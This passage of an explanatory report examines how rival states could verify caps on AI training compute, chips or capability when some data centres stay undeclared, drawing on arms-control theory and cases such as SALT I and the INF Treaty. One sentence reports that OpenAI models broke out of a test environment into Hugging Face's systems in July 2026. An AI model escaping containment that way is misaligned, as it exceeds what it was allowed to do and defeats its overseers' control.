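# Verifying Limits on AI Capability When Some Systems Are Not Declared

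## What an AI limit is and what checking it requires

Verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. In nuclear arms control it has meant counting missiles, visiting bases and photographing them from orbit. Researchers, AI company executives and some politicians now want limits on artificial intelligence. An international limit would also need verification, because a state that complies while its rival does not may end up weaker. As of December 2026, no verified international limit on AI capability exists.

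Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to cap the size of the AI systems they train. Each has data centres the other has never seen, and neither will hand over a full list, partly because some belong to its armed forces. A opens five data centres to inspectors from B, who find everything there within the cap. B still cannot tell whether A has a sixth data centre, which would be the obvious place to break the agreement.

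In this example, B is the verifier, the party doing the checking, and A is the inspected state. In a mutual agreement, A also inspects B, so each state has both roles. The five data centres are declared, meaning A has reported them to B under the agreement. Anything A has not reported is undeclared.

### What an agreement can limit

Developers build an AI model by training it. Specialised chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power that the chips supply. An agreement could set its limit at any of several points in this process, and what an inspector has to see depends on which point is limited.

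The most direct limit applies to what a model can do. An agreement might forbid any model that scores above a set mark on a test of, say, how much it helps someone build a biological weapon. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the AI company OpenAI, argued for a limit of this general kind. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they wanted "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. A capability limit comes closest to what people fear. But to check it, the verifier needs access to the model and a test that both sides trust, and the verifier can't test a model whose existence is secret.

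An agreement can instead cap the computation used to train a model. This is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed they reach in practice, times the seconds they run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If A and B set their cap at 10²⁶ FLOP per model, and chips reach 40 per cent of their top speed, a site with 100,000 H100s would hit the cap in about a month, and one with 10,000 would hit it in under ten months. A small hidden data centre can therefore break the same cap as a large one if it stays hidden for longer.

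A limit could also apply to the number of chips. Because chip models differ in speed, chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total processing power. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. A verifier can look for chips because they are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power, but a chip count doesn't show what the chips are used for. American export controls already restrict the chips that Chinese buyers can get, but the United States imposes those rules alone, and they are no substitute for a limit that both states accept and can check on each other.

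Finally, an agreement can restrict how a model is used without limiting its size or ability. In November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping reached an understanding of this type, that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Limits on use are hard to check because the same chips running the same model can serve a hospital in the morning and a military targeting team in the afternoon.

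Caps on computation and chips are proxy limits, which restrict something measurable that stands in for the capability of concern. Domestic politics already involves a choice between limiting a proxy and limiting the capability itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed principles for US legislation in late November 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei considered two ways to slow the strongest models: limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving them, or barring companies from training or deploying models past a given capability level without safeguards to match. He preferred the limit by capability and left regulators to set the thresholds. Such a limit is easier to apply within a country than between rival states, because a national regulator can demand to see the model.

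### Declared and undeclared activity

Whatever the limit, a verifier has to determine whether the declared activities comply with it and whether there are any undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the US research organisation RAND, adapts this division from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material.

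For declared activities, the verifier first checks that the models and their outputs were produced as the inspected state reports, and then that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For example, the verifier might confirm that a training run used the stated data and stayed under the cap, and then run the agreed safety tests on the resulting model.

Undeclared activity can take place inside a known data centre. State A might report that a data centre was used for weather forecasting all spring, even though half of its chips were training a model. So the verifier needs an account of everything a known site has computed. It also needs assurance that no one has a hidden data centre, or enough chips scattered across many smaller sites to do the same work. Baker and colleagues count such scattered chips as a single cluster if one organisation controls them.

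Their framework covers only large-scale activity, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They suggest that a practical agreement might set the threshold much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because the most advanced developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025. Such a threshold exempts universities and ordinary businesses from inspection. It can also miss dangerous activity, because a finished model can be dangerous while running on far fewer chips than it took to train. Small violations are also hard to distinguish from noise, because many checking methods rely on sampling and estimates.

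Showing that nothing undeclared exists is the harder task. At a declared site, the verifier knows where to look and what it should find, and it can ask for records and compare them with the building's power use. If the inspected state refuses, an agreement can treat the refusal as a breach of procedure, and nuclear inspectors have tended to read refusals as a sign of something worse. None of this works for a building the verifier doesn't know about, because it can't request the records or learn anything from a refusal.

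Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A has a hidden data centre, and B's search methods would find such a site half the time. If B searches and finds nothing, the chance that A is hiding one falls to 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7), or about 18 per cent. If the methods would find the site nine times in ten, an empty search lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general one discovery can settle the matter against A, while an empty search only shifts the odds, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. B also has to estimate how good its search is against an opponent who is trying to defeat it.

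Strong checks at declared sites do little to make up for a weak search for hidden ones. A state that means to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so, as Baker and colleagues observe, the whole system's chance of detecting a violation is about that of its weakest part. If inspections would expose 95 per cent of violations at declared sites and the search would expose 20 per cent of those at hidden sites, a well-informed cheat has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues add that a state could also split its violation, running a little unreported computation at known sites and a little more at a hidden one, to keep each piece too small to notice.

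### Checking without transparency

An arms agreement usually starts from a baseline, an agreed account of what each party holds when the agreement begins. A and B have no baseline they trust. If B's satellites find an unfamiliar data centre in the second year, B cannot tell whether A built it after signing or already had it and left it off the list. Reductions are also hard to define, because a promise to cut chip stocks by a third means little when the parties don't agree on the starting total.

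Each state also has a fair idea of its own holdings but has to estimate the other's. One state's estimates will be better if it has better satellites or if the other's companies publish more about what they build. The less informed state has reason to assume the worst, while the better informed one may be sure of a violation but unable to prove it without revealing how it found out.

States will not open some systems to inspection at all, chiefly those of their military and intelligence services. Information that proves compliance can also expose a state's secrets or weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Negotiators can put such systems in an excluded category, which the agreement exempts from its limits or its reporting. They can also apply the limit to these systems and accept that nobody will check it. Either way, the size threshold matters again because,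 as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, a narrow military application may often need only small-scale AI and could stay below the threshold without any concealment.

What a verifier can do depends on how much the inspected state cooperates. Cooperative checking is any checking that needs that state's consent, including declarations, site visits, interviews with staff, and devices that monitor chips or their power supply. National technical means are ways of watching another state without its cooperation, such as satellites and signals intelligence, which is the interception of communications and other electronic signals. Cooperative methods can show what the chips inside a building are computing, but only in buildings that the state admits to having. National technical means can cover a whole country, but from orbit a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one serving video,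 and a verifier that has located a site still needs much more evidence to establish what it does.

Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of checking. One is national intelligence work, which also includes human sources and cyber operations. A state may be able to do this alone, though its effectiveness is uncertain and third parties have trouble confirming the findings. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. The layers that depend on chips and monitoring devices could give more precise answers, but in July 2025 they judged that a determined state could probably evade these layers until researchers solved a long list of technical problems. Overall, they conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with a good deal of redundancy, but this assumes a degree of cooperation that A and B have not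 offered each other.

### What exists in December 2026

People inside the AI industry have said openly that the means of checking a limit are missing. In late July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The statement says the world lacks these tools today, and it lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) gave a slightly higher count and stressed that the signatories wanted the option to slow down but were not yet asking any company to do so. A company that slows alone falls behind its rivals, so the companies want a neutral party that can confirm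 they are all slowing at the same time. The statement does not commit any government to action, propose a particular limit or describe how to check one.

The main development between governments is a dialogue between the United States and China. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). American documents call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

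The channel addresses a real danger. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A similar break-in across the Pacific could look like a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. This arrangement would create a small duty to declare, but it would not help either side discover incidents the other doesn't report, and a state with a secret data centre is unlikely to report an accident inside it.

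Plans for the November round were no broader. A Chinese preview, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed common standards for classifying risks, the procedure for reporting incidents, and a wider role for other countries. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Neither account mentions a cap on capability, computation or chips. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted on 13 November that Bessent's remarks left unclear whether the incident channel was working yet.

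Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would draw them up or how they would apply. Both governments had also confirmed a session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report in 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day, and no result is publicly known as of 5 December.

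The dialogue and the incident channel may still build habits that a later agreement could use, such as reporting to each other and agreeing on what words like "incident" mean. So far they require neither state to stay below any level of capability or to list any data centres. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thought Trump's confidence in an American lead made it easier for the president to approve talks. Trump made his announcement after that comment, and the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

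## Why states leave out weapons they cannot check

States have rarely agreed to arms control, even when a deal would have saved both sides money and reduced their risks. A common explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors go wherever they wanted. Their theory explains why states seldom offer this.

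### Two conditions on monitoring

Inspectors who visit a missile base to look for banned missiles also see its radars, its guards and the weapons that the agreement permits. That knowledge would help the verifying state in a war. Coe and Vaynman set two conditions for a deal. Monitoring must make detection likely enough that the inspected state prefers to comply. It must also reveal so little else that the verifying state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. More intrusive inspections improve detection but make it more tempting to exploit the information. A middle level of monitoring satisfies both conditions for some weapons, but no level does for others.

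Coe and Vaynman derive this from a model of two states that bargain over and over. In each round the verifier either makes an offer on the issues in dispute or takes a costly step, such as a military strike or an arms build-up. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, answers the offer, and then decides whether to arm in secret. Secret arming costs k and succeeds within the round with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, monitoring catches the attempt with probability τ. A deal can hold only if

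δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides from arming and conflict. G is the gain from arming successfully rather than being punished for cheating, and δ is a number just below 1 that discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the verifier can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating forfeits it. Better monitoring raises τ, which increases the left-hand side. A weapon that a state could build quickly, or that would greatly change the balance of power, raises the temptation and so requires better monitoring.

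When national technical means give a high enough τ, the states can make a deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise, they need an open deal with cooperative checking, and the second condition applies. If inspections are both necessary and too dangerous, there is no deal.

Without the transparency-security trade-off, states in the model can always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They could increase monitoring until the verifier would notice any violation at once, and a cheating state would then gain nothing it couldn't have had without an agreement. On this theory, a weapon's power alone never prevents states from agreeing to limit it.

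Some invented numbers illustrate how the two conditions interact. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, compared with 0 for no agreement. Cheating is worth 40 to a state that escapes detection and −10 to one that doesn't. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 40(1 − p) − 10p = 40 − 50p on average. Complying is at least as good as cheating when 10 ≥ 40 − 50p, or p ≥ 0.6.

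Suppose that inspections good enough to reach p also expose secrets worth 20p². The loss grows faster than p because inspectors have to enter increasingly sensitive places. A state suffers this loss whether or not it cheats, so the threshold for deterring cheating is still 0.6. But no state will sign if it loses more from exposure than the 10 it gains from restraint, and 20p² reaches 10 when p is about 0.71. A deal is therefore possible when p is between 0.6 and 0.71. If the loss is 40p² instead, the states will accept monitoring only up to p = 0.5. That is too little to deter cheating, so they make no deal, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

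Satellites can make a deal possible again in the harder case. If they provide a detection chance of 0.4 by themselves, inspections add a further 0.2, and only the inspections expose anything, the loss from exposure is 40 × 0.2² = 1.6.

How much an inspection exposes depends on the weapon and the state. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, while bomb-making is small and quick and could happen on any of many military bases. Inspectors looking for bomb-making would therefore have to search bases that hold unrelated secrets. A state with a free press and civilian-owned plants also has less to lose from inspections than one whose army runs the factories.

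### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. One set followed the Gulf War of 1991, when UN inspectors tried to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American intelligence couldn't settle this from outside. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and it came to light. Inspectors therefore wanted to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which ran the concealment. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

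In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence of Iraq's motives, but the conclusion about the war is less well supported, because part of their case that inspectors could have satisfied Washington rests on the Iraq Survey Group, which searched after the invasion, in an occupied country.

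Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new battleship. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to check because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. France would accept limits on air and land forces only with inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would show how little it had in store, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw this, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that inspectors would show Japan how weakly it held the Philippines.

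The Cold War evidence is more useful because it includes pairs of similar negotiations with different results. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' missile and bomber forces, with inspectors on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused inspections, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. The two governments signed a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. By then American satellites could count Soviet launchers, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections. Negotiators also switched from capping missiles, which satellites couldn't count, to capping the silos and submarines that launched them.

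In talks on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place in the early 1980s, because the missiles' mobile launchers could hide from satellites. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors could demand to visit any site in the United States, even a cereal factory. The 1987 treaty was more modest. One Soviet factory made a permitted missile with the same first stage as a banned one, so American inspectors used an X-ray sensor at the factory exit to measure the second stage without opening the canister. American officials knew that some violations could still go undetected. Soviet leaders had decided that secrecy mostly hid their army's disorganisation.

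These cases fit the theory, but Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety rather than at random. They add that the arms races involved account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how much the cases matter, not how often the trade-off was the deciding factor in other failed talks.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

States have managed to limit aircraft and ships, which have both military and civilian uses, as AI does. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why some of these technologies are harder to control than others, and propose two tests.

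One test is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the objects look like, whether military and civilian versions are made differently, where and how they are deployed, and how quickly a civilian version can be converted to a military one. When the two uses look alike, the verifier needs more intrusive monitoring. The other test is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology can reveal military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

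Vaynman and Volpe applied these tests to 24 weapons technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970; satellites until 1970. States reached agreements and had several ways to check them. | Warships, aircraft, artillery, armoured vehicles and others, 16 cases in all. Many agreements, which relied on national technical means or restricted where and when inspectors could go. |
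| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons; biotechnology until 1953; early rockets and others. Some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; biotechnology since 1953; satellites since 1970; motor vehicles. Almost no agreements. |

They call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone" because the verifier needs intrusive inspections there and the inspected state has the most to lose from them. Nuclear technology falls outside it because reactors and enrichment plants have few other uses, so inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

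The inspection of Germany after the First World War shows what checking in the dead zone would involve. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production, and Allied inspectors had to check about 7,000 factories whose machines could often make both civilian and military goods. According to Vaynman and Volpe, one firm disguised artillery production as railway work, and inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits. Germany tolerated this because it had lost the war, but neither the United States nor China would accept such terms today.

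Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities for space flights as for its missile force. By the early 1970s, its missiles sat in hardened silos, while its space rockets were larger and launched from well-known open pads. On their account, agreement became possible more because missiles and space rockets had become different than because satellite images had improved. For AI, this would mean sharper satellite images won't help much as long as permitted and forbidden data centres look the same.

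One weakness of the theory is what counts as support for it. Biotechnology falls in the dead zone, yet states did sign a ban on biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support because the ban has serious verification problems. But if a missing treaty and a treaty without proper checks both confirm the theory, few outcomes could contradict it. It is safer to conclude that states have found almost no way to verify limits on such technologies, even where they agreed to limits.

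### Data centres, model weights and AI-enabled weapons

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Their forecast covers AI in general, but the parts of an AI system that an agreement might limit differ, so the two tests are worth applying to each part.

Military data centres are hard to tell from civilian ones, and hard to inspect without exposing secrets. Both kinds can hold the same chips, and an operator can switch between uses by loading different software. A single building may serve banks, hospitals and a defence ministry, so inspecting it could put all their secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers just as poorly on both counts. But they left these technologies out of their 29 cases because they are not weapons in themselves and states had seen little to gain from limiting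 them. The lack of past limits on computers is therefore not evidence that they can't be limited.

An agreement can also make verification easier by covering military and civilian uses alike. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Any vehicle factory would then have been a violation, and spies could have found it, but the economy would have had to do without cars or lorries. A cap on all very large training runs would work the same way with much less sacrifice, since most uses of AI would remain legal. The verifier would no longer have to determine whether a model is for military or civilian use, but would still have to tell a large training run from ordinary inference.

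Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to check. They are stored in a computer file that satellites cannot detect and that anyone who has it can copy quickly. Like the chips that run them, weights can serve civilian or military users, so the file may give no sign of its purpose. Inspection is also unusually dangerous. A visitor to a missile factory might learn how to build a better missile, but an inspector who copied the weights would leave with the finished product.

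Whether states can verify a limit on AI-enabled weapons depends on what the agreement limits. A warship is recognizable whether or not software aims its guns, so states could count robotic warships much as they counted battleships. Checking a limit on the ships' autonomy would require access to their software, which is among the things a navy would least want a rival to see. Small drones present the same software problem and are also hard to count, because military and commercial models look alike.

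Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour when they can't check possession. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026, on keeping humans involved in military decisions made with AI, is one such rule. The drawback is that a verifier learns of a violation only after the damage is done. Under the Trump-Xi understanding, it might not learn even then, because a strike that a person approved can look the same as one that nobody approved.

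### Stalled talks and narrower treaties

A weapon that states can't check may block an agreement on everything else, or negotiators may drop it and sign the rest. British resistance to inspections helped defeat several attempts at general disarmament between the wars. In the early 1960s, the superpowers couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to police underground nuclear tests, so they banned only tests in the air, under water and in space. Talks on anti-satellite weapons, which were separate from the missile negotiations, stalled in the late 1970s, but the SALT II missile treaty went ahead in 1979.

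Dropping a category makes sense only if the remaining agreement is still worth having, and it is worth much less if each state can move its money and engineers into the omitted weapon. Suppose that, in the earlier example, this reduces the value of restraint from 10 to 4 and the payoffs from cheating stay the same. Compliance then requires 4 ≥ 40 − 50p, or a detection chance of at least 0.72. The states will accept that much monitoring only if the harm from exposure is less than about 7.7p², compared with 20p² before. To be worthwhile, the omission therefore has to remove most of the dangerous inspections. It can do this when the secrets are concentrated in a few places. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for bombs. Coe and Vaynman think that a deal covering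 those bases might have been too unsafe for Iran to accept, because the United States could have used the visits to choose targets.

The value of an AI treaty with exemptions would depend largely on how easily a state could move forbidden work to the exempt systems. A treaty that capped civilian data centres but exempted military ones would achieve little if an army could train the same models on its own chips.

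### Other reasons for leaving a weapon out

States might leave out the weapons they value most and use the difficulty of verification as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. Yet value alone doesn't predict what states omit. States limited battleships in 1922 and long-range missiles in 1972, though battleships were central to naval power and the missiles to nuclear strategy.

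A state may also shape an agreement to protect a lead. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds this in the American preparations for the 1972 treaty on defences against ballistic missiles. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation. But Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy David Packard believed that American technology would eventually produce the better system, so they wanted to keep a small deployment and the right to test, and accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating in return. Their view shaped the treaty, which allowed testing at agreed sites.

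Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to have it cheaply, through a deal that preserves its lead. That works if both sides can agree on what the lead is and expect it to last, but in AI the lead may be changing too fast. An article from the US defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. The article also calls it a mistake to count and cap AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, which applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI, points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance that neither could win. It warns that an AI race may offer no such basis for restraint, because the winner might gain a lasting monopoly.

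Governments may also have too little interest in a deal for verification to matter. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that today's leaders see little harm in going without arms control, and that it took the Cuban missile crisis to persuade their Cold War predecessors otherwise. If a government appears eager for an agreement, its rival may also demand concessions on other disputes in exchange.

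These explanations differ on what should happen when checking becomes easier. If verification is the obstacle, states should agree to limit an omitted weapon once there is a new sensor or a safer inspection procedure, even though the weapon's military value hasn't changed. If value or advantage is the obstacle, they should find new objections. The explanations also differ on which states should object. A state protecting its lead should resist limits where it is ahead and welcome them where it is behind, while a state protecting its secrets should resist inspections in both cases. Private records are better evidence than speeches, given the insincere American offers. They can also show that a state had several motives at once. The 1964 freeze, for instance, would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, so the Soviets had reason to refuse even without the inspections.

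It is hard to tell whether states leave out a weapon because they cannot check it or because they value it too much to limit it. States work hardest to hide the weapons they value most, which makes those weapons the hardest to check. A fair test for AI would be to offer both governments a method that could confirm that a military data centre complies and reveal almost nothing else. A government that still refused would probably have reasons other than secrecy.

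### Why agreements come when they do

The trade-off usually changes slowly, so it doesn't fully explain why rivals who have refused a deal for years suddenly sign one. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), looks for an explanation in domestic politics, using a collection of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. A new leader, a cabinet change or public unrest makes other states less sure of what to expect, and Vaynman argues that this uncertainty makes agreements more likely. States that had trusted each other informally may hedge by writing down a lightly monitored agreement. States that had been sure the other would cheat may now think restraint has a chance, and risk a deal if it comes with intensive monitoring. They may do so even if they have only gone from 90 per cent confidence that the rival would cheat to something nearer 50.

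The intermediate-range missile treaty is one of Vaynman's examples. In September 1987, three months before the signing, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and political scandals. This complicates Coe and Vaynman's use of the same treaty, because the political change and the safer inspection procedures came at about the same time, and either could explain why the treaty was signed. If Vaynman is right, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could make an AI agreement possible before any new verification technology exists. But two governments that expect each other to cheat would still want intensive monitoring, and would have to decide which of their own data centres they would let a rival inspect.

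## What happened to weapons left out of past agreements

When negotiators leave out a weapon they cannot check, states may escape the limits by building more of it, or the later agreement meant to cover it may stall, sometimes for decades. A growing stockpile doesn't by itself prove that a state is escaping the limits, because the state might have built the same weapons without any treaty.

### Underground tests after 1963

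The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space, but a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph. American officials therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They asked for about 20 visits a year, then came down to seven, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. American scientists had also pointed out that a state could muffle a test by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In August 1963 the three governments settled for a ban on tests everywhere except underground.

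All three countries kept to the ban on testing above ground, and radioactive fallout dropped, but the number of tests did not. The two superpowers carried out about 520 tests in the ten years to the end of 1963 and about 560 in the next ten. The earlier period includes a pause of almost three years, so the pace did slow compared with the years of active testing. Still, about two-thirds of all the tests the superpowers ever conducted came after the treaty. The US military chiefs had supported the treaty on condition that the underground programme stayed large and continuous.

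Agreement on a full ban took another 33 years. A 1974 treaty capped the size of underground explosions, but states opened a full ban for signature only in 1996, after the United States and Russia had both stopped testing. The ban has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, their latest stockpile estimate for the Federation of American Scientists.

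Governments still argue about hidden tests. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out an explosive test on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide its testing. His speech gave no supporting data.

### Warheads after SALT I

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't see. The United States had already begun to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads that could each hit a different target.

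During the 1970s the United States put missiles with three warheads into 550 silos that had held single-warhead missiles. It also refitted 31 submarines, each with 16 launch tubes, for missiles that carried about ten. Those 1,046 launchers had been able to threaten one target each, and after the changes they could threaten about 6,600 in total. Between 1972 and 1979, the number of American strategic warheads, including those for bombers, rose from about 5,700 to about 9,200, and the Soviet total rose from about 2,500 to about 5,000. By September 1990 each side had more than 10,000, although the United States had slightly fewer missile launchers than when it signed SALT I.

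Both governments had proposed limits on MIRVs in 1970. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment, but it required inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing. American officials objected that once a state had tested a MIRV, nobody could tell from outside which of its missiles carried one. They were right, but the United States was also several years ahead and reluctant to give up its lead. Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had MIRVs. By the late 1970s the United States had lost its lead, and the larger Soviet missiles could carry more warheads than American ones.

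SALT I is the clearest example of escape among these cases, because the number of missile launchers stayed flat under its limit while the number of warheads, which it did not limit, multiplied. The treaty did not cause all of this growth, since the American programme to put several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) on a single missile was already under way. A second treaty, signed in 1979, would have capped the number of missiles with MIRVs, but the US Senate never approved it. The superpowers first agreed to cap warheads in 1991 in START I, which also let inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles.

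### How the INF Treaty brought an omitted weapon in

The SALT agreements also left out missiles with too short a range to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, mainly because the two sides could not agree on whether to count American aircraft based in Europe as well, not because of verification. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe, and by the mid-1980s it had more than 400 launchers. It needed to replace older missiles aimed at Europe in any case, so only part of this growth can count as a way around the SALT limits. NATO began to deploy new American missiles in response in 1983.

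The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each had given the other a list of its missiles and sites. Inspectors checked the list, watched the missiles being destroyed and came back at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and less often later. Once a team had named the site it wanted to see, its hosts had nine hours to get it there. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The permitted number was zero, so a single banned missile would have proved a violation.

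An omitted weapon can therefore come under strict limits later, once both sides are willing to accept inspectors. In this case, the limits came 15 years after SALT I, and only after a large build-up on both sides. Inspectors could visit only the sites on the agreed list, so each side had to rely on national technical means to find any others.

The treaty itself did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and it allowed states to test such missiles from fixed stands on land. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. According to US intelligence, Russia first tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed stand, and then over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could look legal by itself. Russia denied the violation, and the United States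 left the treaty in 2019. Kristensen and colleagues report that debris found in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine.

### Cruise missiles at sea

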